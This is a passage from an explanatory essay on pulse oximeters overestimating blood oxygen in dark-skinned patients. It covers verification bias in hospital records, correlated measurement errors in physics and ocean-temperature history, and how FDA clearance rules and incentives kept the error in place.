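| Low reading, blood test | 56 | 72 |
| Low reading, no blood test | 14 | 18 |
| Normal reading, blood test | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Normal reading, no blood test | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| True miss rate | 30% | 10% |
| Miss rate in the records | 2.6% | 0.7% |

Anyone who audited these records would conclude that the oximeter catches more than 97% of cases in both groups. The ratio between the groups rises from 3 to nearly 4, but it depends on one or two patients. In 21% of such hospitals, the records would contain no missed cases among dark-skinned patients. In 37%, they would contain at least as many missed cases among light-skinned patients as among dark-skinned ones. The pattern becomes clear only when someone pools the records of many patients, as the Michigan team did in 2020.

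Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, seven years before Jubran and Tobin's study of ventilated patients. It divides each count by the share of readings of that kind that led to a test. The 56 detected cases represent 56 / 0.8 = 70 patients and the 1.5 missed cases represent 1.5 / 0.05 = 30, which recovers the true rate of 30%. But a real hospital finds a whole number of missed cases. The corrected rate is zero if it finds none, 22% if it finds one, and 36% if it finds two.

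This instability is a general weakness of the method. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the reference test. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random sick person above a random healthy one. The true AUC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell anywhere from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of only 100 people who all had the reference test would be about as precise. Cronin and Vickers also reexamined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%.

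Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies of medical tests from 1976 to 1980, which found verification bias that the researchers had not recognized in 26% of the studies. Another review found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

The Michigan team used a different measure, the share of reassuring readings that were wrong. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that such a share is unbiased if the reading alone decides who has the reference test. If the example also included 900 dark-skinned patients with enough oxygen and normal readings, 30 of the 930 normal readings would be wrong, or 3.2%. Blood tests after a random 5% of those normal readings would find the same share on average.

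In practice, doctors also test patients who look unwell despite a normal reading. If they test 20% of the 30 missed patients and 4% of the 900 others, they find low oxygen in 6 of 42 tests, or 14%. Machine-learning researchers call this problem selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes it in predicting heart disease from electrocardiograms, where a recording with no sign of disease can seem risky because doctors had other reasons to test the patient. Hospital records can therefore understate the share of low-oxygen cases that an oximeter misses and overstate how often a normal reading is wrong.

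Both problems make it hard to estimate the total number of missed cases. Valbuena and colleagues calculated that Black patients on the veterans' wards had about 573,000 more instances of hidden hypoxemia than they would have had if oximeters worked as well for them as for white patients. To get that number, they had to assume that unchecked normal readings were wrong as often as checked ones. In their 2024 review, Martin and colleagues found that only three of 18 studies of hospital records reported a miss rate.

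### What doctors can learn from experience

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works, such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists looked for common ground and agreed that skilled intuition requires a situation with valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. One of their examples is nurses who could recognize dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive. The nurses had cared for many sick infants, and later results could show them whether they had been right.

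A doctor looking at an oximeter may have other useful cues, such as fast breathing or the patient's skin tone, but rarely learns the true saturation. The few blood test results are too scattered to reveal a pattern. On the veterans' wards, oximeters read 4.0 points too high on average in Black patients and 2.3 points too high in white patients, with standard deviations of 7.3 and 6.6. A doctor who perfectly remembered every pair of oximeter and blood readings would need about 260 pairs from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that 1.7-point difference. At the rate of testing on those wards, a doctor who cared for 15 Black patients every day of the year would need more than 30 years to see 260 blood results from them.

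A single check can also be falsely reassuring. Patients on these wards sometimes had two matched pairs of measurements on the same day. When the first pair showed no hidden hypoxemia, the second still showed it in 2.5% of cases for white patients and 6.5% for Black patients.

If a blood test contradicts the pulse oximeter reading, the patient may have cold fingers or low blood pressure, or may have gotten worse in the minutes between the two measurements. Any of these can be the right explanation, so one discrepancy gives the doctor little reason to suspect skin pigment. If the patient later deteriorates, pneumonia or heart failure is a more obvious cause than a reading that was 3 points too high the day before.

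For most patients, the only check on an oximeter reading is the later course of the illness, which is a poor substitute for a blood test. De Groot and colleagues describe a similar substitution in a study of a bedside test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while most of those who passed only had a phone call a week or so later. The published results made a pass look like good evidence against a fracture, but when de Groot and colleagues recalculated them using X-rays alone, the reliability of a pass fell below the required 97%. Similarly, a patient who recovers from an unnoticed spell of low oxygen leaves no evidence that the oximeter was wrong.

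Regulators can learn only a limited amount from reports of harm, because someone must suspect the oximeter before they can report an incident. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* reports that the British medical regulator said it knew of no incidents in which skin color had adversely affected the use of oximeters in effective care. The paper adds that such cases are hard to identify individually because many factors influence decisions and outcomes.

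Experience can even strengthen a mistaken belief. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. An oximeter does not cause the condition it measures, but a falsely high reading can keep doctors from discovering the error. If the doctor orders no blood test and gives no oxygen because of the reading, the patient's chart looks like that of someone who needed neither.

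### How the error enters later decisions and data

Because of treatment rules, one wrong reading can affect several decisions. COVID-19 guidelines recommended corticosteroids, which reduce deaths, for patients receiving extra oxygen, and staff often used the oximeter to decide who needed that oxygen. Crooks, West and colleagues (2024) warn in *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen to guide medical treatment* that a falsely high reading could therefore delay both treatments. A wrong reading can also affect insurance coverage, because Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, generally covers oxygen at home if a patient's saturation is 88% or lower and accepts oximeter readings as proof.

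Hospitals also combine readings with other signs into risk scores. Britain's National Early Warning Score adds 2 points for an oxygen saturation of 92 or 93% and 1 point for 94 or 95%, so a patient whose true saturation is 93% but is measured as 94% gets 1 point instead of 2. The score also counts breathing rate, which may partly offset the error.

Other parts of a risk score can outweigh an error in the oximeter's oxygen reading, so the error does not mean that the score as a whole underestimates how ill Black patients are. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, examined a score that covers the lungs and five other organ systems. Among 95,549 intensive-care patients, Black patients died less often than white patients with the same score, so the score overestimated their risk.

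Selective testing also distorts the data used to train models that predict who will fall ill, because researchers often label untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang and Sjoding, 2022) shows that this can bias the labels more in groups that doctors test less. In the example with 100 low-oxygen patients in each group, 57.5 dark-skinned and 72.5 light-skinned patients would have low oxygen confirmed in their records, and the rest would be labeled healthy. A model trained on these labels would predict lower risk for dark-skinned patients, although both groups have the same number of cases.

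The stored readings also contain evidence of the error. In *Bias in vital signs*, researchers trained models to guess patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The AUC was 0.72 when saturation came from oximeters and 0.60 when it was measured through a line in an artery, where 0.5 is chance. Differences in illness could explain why the arterial values helped predict ethnicity, but the oximeter values helped more.

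Developers of new instruments may then treat those readings as the truth. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) presents a model that estimates oxygen from a person's breathing, with oximeter readings as the reference. The oximeter readings were higher on average for Black people than for white people, while the model's estimates differed less between the two groups. The paper interprets this as a correction of the oximeter's bias. That is plausible, because breathing signals do not depend on skin color, but only blood tests could show that the estimates were closer to the truth. If oximeters read 1.5 points too high on dark skin, a perfect sensor would score badly against them because it would seem to read 1.5 points too low.

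### Can clinicians correct for the error by judgment?

Doctors also look at how a patient breathes and whether the patient seems confused, and the nurses in Kahneman and Klein's example show that skill in reading such signs can be real. Doctors sometimes order blood tests despite normal readings. To cancel out this error, though, they would have to be more suspicious of the same reading in a dark-skinned patient than in a light-skinned one.

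If clinicians were allowing for the pulse oximeter's error in patients with darker skin, they would start oxygen at higher readings in those patients, and all groups would be about equally ill at that point. Crooks and colleagues studied 7,930 COVID-19 patients in Nottingham. When staff first recorded giving extra oxygen, the median reading was 96% in white, Black and South East Asian patients alike, but Black patients took 1.6 more breaths a minute than white patients of the same age and sex. Some of these readings may date from after the oxygen had begun to work. In a smaller group, which included only 21 Black patients, staff had recorded breathing rates before giving any oxygen, and the difference was 2.7 breaths a minute (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 5.2).

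Gottlieb and colleagues found that Asian, Black and Hispanic patients in intensive care received less extra oxygen than white patients, as Ganga reports in *Health Care Disparities*. The association with race disappeared when the researchers accounted for the gap between each patient's oximeter reading and the oxygen level measured in their blood, as would be expected if staff adjusted the extra oxygen according to the oximeter.

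In the 2023 study by Fawzy and colleagues, there was no sign that doctors' judgment protected Black patients from treatment delays when the oximeter missed their low oxygen. Black patients received COVID-19 drugs after a median of 9.5 hours when the oximeter had missed their need for treatment, compared with 7.4 hours when it had detected it. For white patients, the times were 7.1 and 7.2 hours. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

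The veterans' data are a less direct test of whether doctors distrusted normal readings in Black patients. If they had, they would probably have ordered more blood tests for these patients, but they ordered slightly fewer. Valbuena and colleagues consider whether selective testing could have created the racial gap in hidden hypoxemia. For that to happen, doctors would have had to recognize the condition better in Black patients than in white patients while ordering fewer tests to confirm it, and the researchers know of no data that support this.

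Some doctors may have compensated well, but the evidence suggests that hospital staff as a whole did not. None of these studies observed the decisions directly. A better test would give clinicians the same cases and readings, vary only the patient's skin tone, and record who orders a blood test.

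## When agreement between measurements is mistaken for accuracy

A nurse who doubts an oximeter reading can clip on a second oximeter much more easily than draw arterial blood. If both displays show 93%, the nurse will probably trust the reading. But if both manufacturers calibrated their devices mainly on light-skinned volunteers, both may read 2 points too high on a patient with dark skin. Such a shared error makes instruments agree with each other even though they are all wrong. Shared errors have also led physicists and climate scientists to trust wrong numbers.

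### What averaging cannot remove

Suppose each of n measurements has an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has a variance of

s² × (1/n + r × (n − 1)/n)

The formula follows from splitting each error into two parts. One part is common to all the measurements and has variance r × s². The other differs from one measurement to the next and has variance (1 − r) × s². Averaging divides the variance of the second part by n but leaves the common part unchanged, so the variance of the average never falls below r × s².

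If ten measurements have errors with a standard deviation of s and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, their average has an uncertainty of 0.74s, compared with 0.32s if the errors were independent. A thousand such measurements would only reduce this to 0.71s, about the same as two independent measurements.

The common part of the error also makes the results look more accurate than they are, because it moves them all in the same direction and adds nothing to the scatter between them. The table shows the effect of calculating the uncertainty of ten results from their scatter alone, with all figures in multiples of s.

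| Correlation of errors | Typical scatter of the ten results | Uncertainty calculated from the scatter | Actual uncertainty of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

When the measurements' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the results lie close together and their average is almost ten times as uncertain as it appears. The same arithmetic limits how much a panel of AI judges with shared errors can improve on a single judge.

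*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) retells a parable about the extreme case. A retired captain in Zanzibar fires a gun every day when his watch shows noon, and he sets the watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets his clocks by the gun. The two men could compare times for years without learning that they were both 20 minutes slow. To discover the error, they would need an independent measurement, such as the height of the sun.

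### Millikan's oil drops

The American physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching oil drops fall through air and then rise in an electric field. He calculated each drop's size from its falling speed, then its charge from its size and its falling and rising speeds. Both calculations depend on the viscosity of air, its resistance to flow. The calculated radius is proportional to the square root of the viscosity, and the drag on the drop is proportional to the viscosity times the radius, so the calculated charge is roughly proportional to the viscosity to the power of 1.5. A viscosity value that is 0.4% too low therefore makes the calculated charge of every drop about 0.6% too low.

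Millikan (1910) wrote that only the measurement of the viscosity of air limited the accuracy of his method for measuring the elementary charge. In *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, Millikan (1913) reasoned that measurements of different drops agreed too well for the readings to be at fault, so any appreciable error had to be in the constants of the formula. He had been working on new measurements of those constants for about three years. His result was 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with an error bar of 0.2% according to the American Physical Society, and no other experiment improved on it for a decade.

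The modern value is 1.602, so Millikan's was 0.6% too low, an error of more than three of his own standard deviations. Most of the error came from a value for the viscosity that the American Institute of Physics (AIP) calls "plausible but wrong". Measuring more drops could not have helped, because he used the same viscosity for all of them.

In the late 1920s, physicists began to determine the electron's charge by a method that did not involve air. They measured the wavelength of X-rays with a ruled grating, a surface with finely spaced lines, and then used those X-rays to measure the distance between atoms in a crystal. This distance and the crystal's density give the number of atoms in a known mass. Electrolysis experiments had already shown how much charge that number of atoms carries in a solution, and dividing that charge by the number of atoms gives the electron's charge. Earlier X-ray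 work could not have exposed Millikan's error, because physicists had calculated the distance between atoms from his value of the charge.

SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists published values, some of which appear here in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.

| Year | Physicist and method | Value | Stated uncertainty | Difference from modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan, oil drops | 1.5920 | 0.0030 | −0.64% |
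| 1928 | Wadlund, X-rays | 1.5924 | 0.0023 | −0.61% |
| 1929 | Bäcklin, X-rays | 1.5988 | 0.0048 | −0.21% |
| 1931 | Bearden, X-rays | 1.6031 | 0.0010 | +0.06% |
| 1935 | Bearden, X-rays | 1.6023 | 0.0002 | +0.01% |
| 1936 | Kellström, new viscosity of air | 1.6071 | 0.0037 | +0.31% |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg, oil drops | 1.5850 | 0.0027 | −1.07% |

Bearden's 1931 value was 0.7% above Millikan's, a difference far larger than either man's stated uncertainty. New measurements of viscosity then explained the difference. Kellström's value was too high by slightly more than its stated uncertainty, but much closer to Bearden's X-ray results than to Millikan's value.

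The physicist Richard Feynman made this history famous as a warning about self-deception. In his telling, each new value was a little higher than the last until the values settled at the right one. He said that physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason to reject it, while those who got a number close to his did not look so hard.

The published values do not show this slow climb. They stayed near Millikan's until 1928, rose to about the modern value within three years and then hardly moved, apart from some scattered results with large uncertainties. Wadlund's 1928 result is the best evidence for Feynman's version, because a new method gave almost exactly the old wrong value, four standard deviations below the modern one. But it is one experiment, and an unrelated fault could have caused the same error. Feynman may still have been right about how physicists treated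 unwelcome numbers, because results they rejected would not appear among the published values.

### How often the error bars were too short

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 1986, reprinted 2002) uses Millikan's result as one of its opening examples. Henrion and Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants with later, better ones. If physicists had stated their uncertainties correctly, the better value would fall outside the older measurement's 98% interval (about 2.3 standard deviations to either side) in only 2% of cases.

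The actual share was much higher. Robin Hanson's summary on the blog Overcoming Bias gives 7% for a set of 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven smaller sets, each with 14 to 40 estimates, the share ranged from 7 to 57%, with a median of 14%. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) gives a range of about 10 to 40% for the same results. The statistician W. J. Youden had already reported in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) that the results of two laboratories almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors.

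One reason the uncertainties look too small is that physicists can calculate random error from the scatter of the readings, but have no such calculation for systematic error. To estimate it, they have to imagine what else might be wrong with the apparatus, and they cannot include a fault that nobody has thought of. Selective publication could also have made the uncertainties look too small, if journals had favored surprising results, but Hanson doubts this explanation because physicists in this field publish nearly all their measurements.

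Neither explanation requires any contact between laboratories. Ten teams that each overlooked a different fault would also produce too many surprises, but their errors would point in different directions, so the average of their results would be fairly good. Results that agree closely and are all wrong in the same direction are more worrying. Henrion and Fischhoff give an example from particle physics, a number that describes a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found a fault in the old experiments that explained the difference.

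### Stopping when the answer looks right

The speed of light is a better-documented case, which Isaac describes in detail. In 1935 Michelson, Pease and Pearson published a value of 299,774 kilometers per second, based on almost 3,000 observations with a rotating mirror. Over the next six years Anderson and Hüttel used an electrical method and got 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. Raymond Birge, a physicist who specialized in reviewing such constants, recommended 299,776 in 1942, with an uncertainty of 4. The correct value is about 299,792.5, four of Birge's standard deviations higher.

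In 1957, Birge looked back on the episode. Eight results by six investigators using four completely different methods had agreed with one another twice as well as their stated errors implied. By a rough calculation, eight results with independent errors would agree that closely only about 3% of the time. Birge concluded that the experimenters' behavior had produced the agreement. In his account, any precise experiment has many faults at first, and the investigator stops searching for them once he "gets a result close to the accepted value."

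Suppose an apparatus for measuring the speed of light has two faults, one that lowers the result by 30 km/s and another that lowers it by 15. The first result is about 299,747 km/s. The physicist finds the larger fault, corrects it and gets 299,777. Since the accepted value is 299,776, the work seems finished, and the smaller fault remains. If the accepted value had been the true one, 299,792, the physicist would have kept searching. The correction is honest and improves the result. But other physicists will also stop near 299,776, whatever faults their own equipment has, so their errors become correlated even though their methods have nothing in common.

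Birge's explanation fits the close agreement and the common direction of the errors, but it is inferred after the fact, because nobody recorded when each experimenter stopped looking for errors or what the result was at the time. If the experimenters had overstated their random errors, their results would also have agreed better than expected, but that would not explain why the results were all too low.

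Birge contributed to the problem. He had already recommended 299,776 in 1934, with the same uncertainty of 4, based partly on early data from the rotating-mirror experiment. He later classed that experiment's closely grouped observations as good and its widely spread ones as bad, and used only the good ones to calculate its uncertainty of 6. The standard deviation of all the observations was 13.3, which would have put the correct value less than one and a half standard deviations away.

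During the Second World War, British engineers who guided bombers by radar found that the official value for the speed of light led to systematic discrepancies in their distance measurements. A radar system calculates distance from a signal's travel time and speed, so a speed that is 16.5 km/s too low makes a distance of 300 km come out about 16 meters too short. The engineers largely removed the discrepancies by using 299,787.6 km/s instead.

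After the war, Carl Aslakson found a similar mismatch between radar distances and ground surveys in the United States. He checked the equipment and the calculations, and as a last resort he worked out what speed of light would make each radar distance match the survey. The average was 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently analyzed the same mismatch, and her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s. She also confirmed that the discrepancy varied with distance, which pointed to an error in the assumed speed of light, because a fixed delay in the equipment would have shifted all distances by the same amount.

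Isaac argues that the high precision of the new measurements broke the false agreement. This is plausible, because Anderson and Hüttel stated uncertainties of 10 to 15 km/s and could easily overlook an error of 17, whereas Aslakson's uncertainty was 2.4. But precision had also helped establish the wrong value, since Birge trusted the rotating-mirror result largely because so many observations agreed. The radar engineers could also compare their precise measurements with ground surveys. Where no such check exists, physicists can hide the final number from themselves until they have finished correcting the data, a method called blind analysis.

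### Buckets and engine rooms

Climate scientists cannot repeat a measurement from 1910, so they work out past ocean temperatures from readings that sailors took for other purposes. Chan and colleagues (2019) estimate that 94% of the observations between 1908 and 1941 came from buckets of seawater that sailors hauled on deck and measured with a thermometer. Some of the water evaporates and cools the rest, so these readings tend to be too low. Later, many ships measured the water they took in to cool their engines, which generally gave warmer readings than the buckets did.

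In 1945 the average temperature of the Earth's surface appeared to drop by about 0.3°C. The drop was visible in published graphs for years, but it was part of a slight cooling between 1940 and 1970 that scientists attributed to natural changes in the ocean and to sulfate pollution, which reflects sunlight. *A large discontinuity in the mid-twentieth century in observed global-mean surface temperature* (Thompson, Kennedy and colleagues, 2008) filtered out natural variability, which made the sudden drop stand out, and argued that the drop came from uncorrected errors in the sea temperatures.

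The mix of ships changed when the war ended. According to the paper's figures, as quoted by the blog Climate Audit (2008), American ships made about 80% of the observations from January 1942 to August 1945, and British ships made 5%. From late 1945 to 1949, about 30% were American and 50% British. American ships relied mainly on engine-room readings, while British ships mostly used uninsulated buckets. If engine-room readings were 0.6°C warmer than bucket readings, and their share fell from 80% to 30%, the average would drop by 0.3°C even if the sea temperature stayed the same.

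Researchers had been correcting for buckets, but they assumed that ships stopped using uninsulated ones in January 1942. Earlier research quoted by RealClimate (2008), a blog by climate scientists, contradicts this. Data suggest that Japanese and Dutch ships still used such buckets as late as the 1960s, while American ships seem to have begun switching to engine-room readings by 1920. The correction therefore ended just before many British bucket readings re-entered the record.

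Thompson and colleagues had evidence from the history of the ships and from the suddenness of the drop. According to *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations* (Sippel, Kent and colleagues, 2024), Indian Ocean corals, which record past water temperatures, later provided independent confirmation.

Sippel and colleagues found evidence of another error. Using statistical models trained on climate simulations, they estimated the Earth's average temperature once from land stations alone and once from sea temperatures alone. The two estimates agree well for most of the period since 1850, and both show about 1.1°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s. But from about 1900 to 1930, the sea estimate is on average about 0.26°C colder than the land estimate.

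The gap could be real if the oceans had cooled while the land had not. None of the 602 climate simulations examined contains such a large gap for so long. The models could all lack the same process, so evidence from outside them matters more. At 99 coastal sites with both land and sea readings in the record, the sea cooled significantly more than the land next to it. Corals and other natural records show cooling in the western Atlantic but not across the tropical oceans.

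The ship records point to a likely cause. American instructions told observers to leave the thermometer in the water sample on deck for at least three minutes, during which the water could cool. Relative to modern temperatures, readings thought to be mainly American are about half a degree colder than British ones. Several European fleets also seem to have moved from wooden buckets to canvas ones, which insulate less well. The standard corrections change gradually, so they cannot follow these rapid changes in the mix of fleets and buckets.

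Comparing sea-temperature datasets was little help to climate scientists. Chan and colleagues note that the four major datasets for this period all rely on the same archive of ship observations. Their agreement mainly shows that different teams processed the same readings in similar ways. The air temperatures that sailors measured at night also show some of the cold anomaly, but only until around 1915. This suggests either that some of those years really were colder or that the two kinds of shipboard measurement share an error.

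Birge's account of the speed of light also gives a reason for caution here. Correcting the ocean record would bring it closer to climate models, and scientists who expect that agreement may be too quick to accept the correction. The best answer to this objection is the evidence from coastal stations and corals, which doesn't depend on the models. It makes a substantial error in the ship data likely but doesn't determine the error's exact size. Sippel and colleagues write that a cold bias of a few tenths of a degree probably explains part of the gap.

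Neither correction changes the estimate of total warming since the nineteenth century by much. Correcting the early twentieth-century error would reduce the estimated warming between about 1900 and 1940, so natural variability would have to explain less of it. The lead researcher has presented the finding and its implications for temperature projections to other climate scientists (Sippel, 2025), but that talk was not an independent test.

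### Comparison with the oximeter

Millikan's error lasted about 20 years, the wrong speed of light about 14 and the drop in 1945 more than 60, though none of these cases involved a regulator that approved the instruments or a company that sold them. An error can therefore survive for decades without a commercial motive for keeping it. This weakens any account of the oximeter that relies only on manufacturers and regulators, though they may still have mattered.

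Physicists had a better excuse than doctors for missing their error. When Millikan published, no other method could measure the electron's charge accurately enough to contradict him, and physicists abandoned his value within a few years of the first precise X-ray results. Doctors could check oximeters against arterial blood from the beginning, but few people compared enough results from Black and white patients.

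Errors in the ocean record differed between fleets, much as oximeter errors differ between skin tones. The physics experiments are a less close parallel because every electron has the same charge, so no group of people got worse readings than another. American and British ocean readings differed both before and after August 1945, and the record dropped suddenly because the mix of the two changed. A change in the mix of patients may also have helped the Michigan doctors notice the oximeter's error in 2020.

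The cases differ most in what people had to do after they found the error. Physicists could start using a new value for the speed of light as soon as they accepted it, and climate scientists can recalculate old temperatures from the stored readings. For oximeters, a manufacturer has to develop and test a better device, and hospitals have to buy it to replace the ones they already use.

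## How approval rules and incentives kept the error in place

The FDA has to clear a new medical oximeter before a company can sell it in the United States, through a process called the 510(k), named after a section of American drug and device law. The company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an oximeter already legally on the market, but does not have to prove from scratch that the device is safe and effective. This saves companies from repeating old work, but it also means that a weakness in an old test can affect devices designed decades later.

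### Clearance by comparison

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), a guidance document for manufacturers, describes the steps for getting a new oximeter cleared. The company chooses a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market, and compares the two in a table covering the intended patients, where the sensor goes on the body, the accuracy and the alarms. It explains why none of the differences makes the new device less safe or effective. It also tests the new device against arterial blood. Once the FDA clears the device, another company can use it as a predicate.

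Suppose an oximeter from 1995 reads 2 points too high on dark skin. A 2005 model with the same error is equivalent to it in that respect, and so is a 2015 model that uses the 2005 one as its predicate. Companies have to explain how a new device differs from the old one, but that requirement doesn't cover an error both devices share.

The blood test is an independent check that could break this chain, but companies can often skip it. A hospital monitor may contain an oximeter module from another manufacturer. If the FDA has already cleared that module with its sensor and cable, the monitor's maker can submit the old clearance numbers in place of an accuracy study. The maker then only has to show on a test bench that the module's readings reach the monitor uncorrupted. A single test on a small group of volunteers can therefore support a series of products.

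The rules also made it easier to leave an error alone than to fix it. The FDA generally requires a new 510(k), usually with new tests on volunteers, for a major change to the algorithm or the sensor's optics. A company that corrected its algorithm for dark skin would have had to go through this process, while a competitor that changed nothing could keep selling its device.

Such rules make sense because retesting an unchanged module means lowering the blood oxygen of more volunteers and drawing their arterial blood, and would reveal little if the original test was sound. The system therefore depended heavily on the quality of the original test.

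### The 2013 test and who followed it

The FDA recommended testing at least 10 healthy volunteers of varying age, sex and skin pigmentation, and collecting at least 200 pairs of measurements. At least two volunteers, or 15% of the group if that was more, were to have dark skin, so two were enough in any group of up to 13. The FDA recommended an ARMS limit of 3.0 points for clips and wraps that shine light through the tissue, and 3.5 for ear clips and for sensors that measure reflected light.

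Two dark-skinned volunteers are too few to reveal a gap of the usual size. Kumudhini Hendrix, a chief medical officer at the FDA, acknowledged this and other weaknesses at a 2024 meeting of outside experts. Hendrix's slides, published with Lee, Quinn and Patel's *Pulse Oximeters*, list the small number of participants, the subjective assessment of skin color, the single pooled accuracy figure and the lack of any analysis at the thresholds doctors use. Another listed weakness is that testers could warm the volunteers' hands to improve circulation, which nurses cannot do for every patient in intensive care.

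Judging skin color by eye could weaken even the two-person minimum. When Leeb and colleagues compared a commonly used color scale with an instrument, the scale often classified people as darkly pigmented when the instrument did not. A company could therefore have met the recommendation in good faith without testing anyone with very dark skin.

The recommendation was also not binding. Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues examined how companies responded to it, in a study that appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2024. They searched 767 public summaries of oximeter clearances for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color. Sleep Review gives the results:

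| Period | Summaries | Summaries with at least one of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012, before the guidance | 412 | 17 (4.1%) |
| 2013–2015 | 87 | 12 (13.8%) |
| 2016–2024, after the guidance | 268 | 67 (25.0%) |

The share rose sixfold, so the guidance probably had some effect, but three quarters of the later summaries still did not mention the subject. Those that did often just called the volunteers "dark" or "light", or gave only their ethnic background.

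The 25% does not measure compliance, because a public summary is shorter than the full submission and a company may have tested dark-skinned volunteers without mentioning it in the summary. Some summaries probably also cover products that contain an already cleared module and did not need a new accuracy study. A summary that does include one of the terms, meanwhile, may describe a test that fell short of 15%. The study shows more clearly that a hospital reading these summaries could rarely find out how an oximeter performed on dark skin.

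### What incident reports contained

Once a device is on the market, the FDA relies partly on reports of malfunctions and injuries. Lee and colleagues, who also work for the agency, describe a search of the 12,248 oximeter reports it received between January 2000 and October 2023. About 92% concerned malfunctions. Staff read the 681 reports that described a death or contained the word "skin". In 101 of these, the oximeter may have given a wrong reading, and three mentioned skin pigmentation.

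By contrast, 16 reports concerned oximeters that kept showing readings after the patient had died, an error no one at the bedside could overlook. A reading of 94% in a patient whose true saturation is 91% looks normal, so nobody reports it. Valbuena and colleagues estimated that there were 573,000 extra instances of hidden hypoxemia among Black veterans. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, the true number would still far exceed the three reports.

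The search could have missed relevant reports, because a nurse might describe a wrong reading in a Black patient without using the word "skin". But the FDA would not have learned much about pigment from reports without that word. In 85 of the 101 reports of possible inaccuracy, staff found too little information to assess the reason.

### Who could have acted, and at what cost

Manufacturers were in the best position to reduce the error, since only they knew their calibration curves. But testing more dark-skinned volunteers than the minimum could keep a device from being cleared, even though it would measure the error better. By the earlier formula for the pooled ARMS, an oximeter that has a random error of 2 points and reads 4 points too high only on dark skin meets the FDA's limit if 15% of the readings come from dark-skinned volunteers, but fails if half of them do.

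Improving the device would also have brought in little money. Hospitals saw a pooled accuracy figure (ARMS), which might hardly differ between an oximeter whose accuracy varied with skin color and one whose accuracy didn't. A company that published its own results by skin color risked lawsuits and lost sales while its competitors published nothing.

These obstacles did not stop every company. Masimo says it had calibrated and tested its sensors on mixed groups, but its executives published their comparison only in 2022, after the Michigan letter had given customers a reason to ask for one. That timing fits the idea that companies report such results when it helps their sales, though one example is weak evidence.

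Hospitals could have cheaply searched their own records for the error, as the Michigan doctors eventually did. Acting on the result would have cost more. An oximeter's sensor, cable and monitor work as a system, so switching to a different one might have meant replacing equipment at many bedsides. Hospitals also had no reliable way to choose a better model.

*Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025), a comment to the FDA for the consumer group Public Citizen, discusses 33 oximeters tested by a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. They cost between $10 and $5,999, and their error (ARMS) ranged from 1.4 to 7.75 percentage points. Thirteen exceeded the FDA's 2013 limit. The more expensive devices were not consistently more accurate, so a hospital that could not compare accuracy had good reason to choose by price and compatibility with its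 existing monitors.

The FDA had more power than anyone else outside the companies. According to RAPS, an organization for regulatory professionals, a device counts as misbranded if its labeling is misleading or lacks adequate warnings, and the agency can ask a company to start a recall. But FDA staff would have needed evidence about a particular model to act, and the tests they recommended did not provide it. Abrams writes that as of March 2025, the FDA had not recalled any oximeter for poor accuracy.

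The FDA must have known about the issue, because it recommended including dark-skinned volunteers. It published a draft of the 2013 guidance in July 2007, the year Feiner and colleagues reported errors in most of the devices they tested, but took more than five years to issue the final version. A stricter test would have taken more FDA staff time and drawn objections from companies, while the patients who might have benefited did not know they had a reason to complain.

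Researchers had evidence of the error but no authority to make companies act on it. Jubran and Tobin suggested better algorithms, and Bickler and colleagues suggested warning labels, but companies did not have to adopt either.

This account of motives is an inference from costs. Internal documents from companies or hospitals would be better evidence, because people who do nothing may not have thought about a problem. Still, whoever paid for a correction would have received little of the benefit, which helps to explain why the devices changed so little even though companies, regulators and researchers all had some knowledge of the error for years.

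### Pressure after 2020

In February 2021, two months after the Michigan letter, the FDA warned patients and health workers that oximeters could be inaccurate. It listed skin pigmentation as a possible cause, along with poor circulation, skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish. In 2022 it began working with UCSF and Stanford University on studies of hospitalized adults and children.

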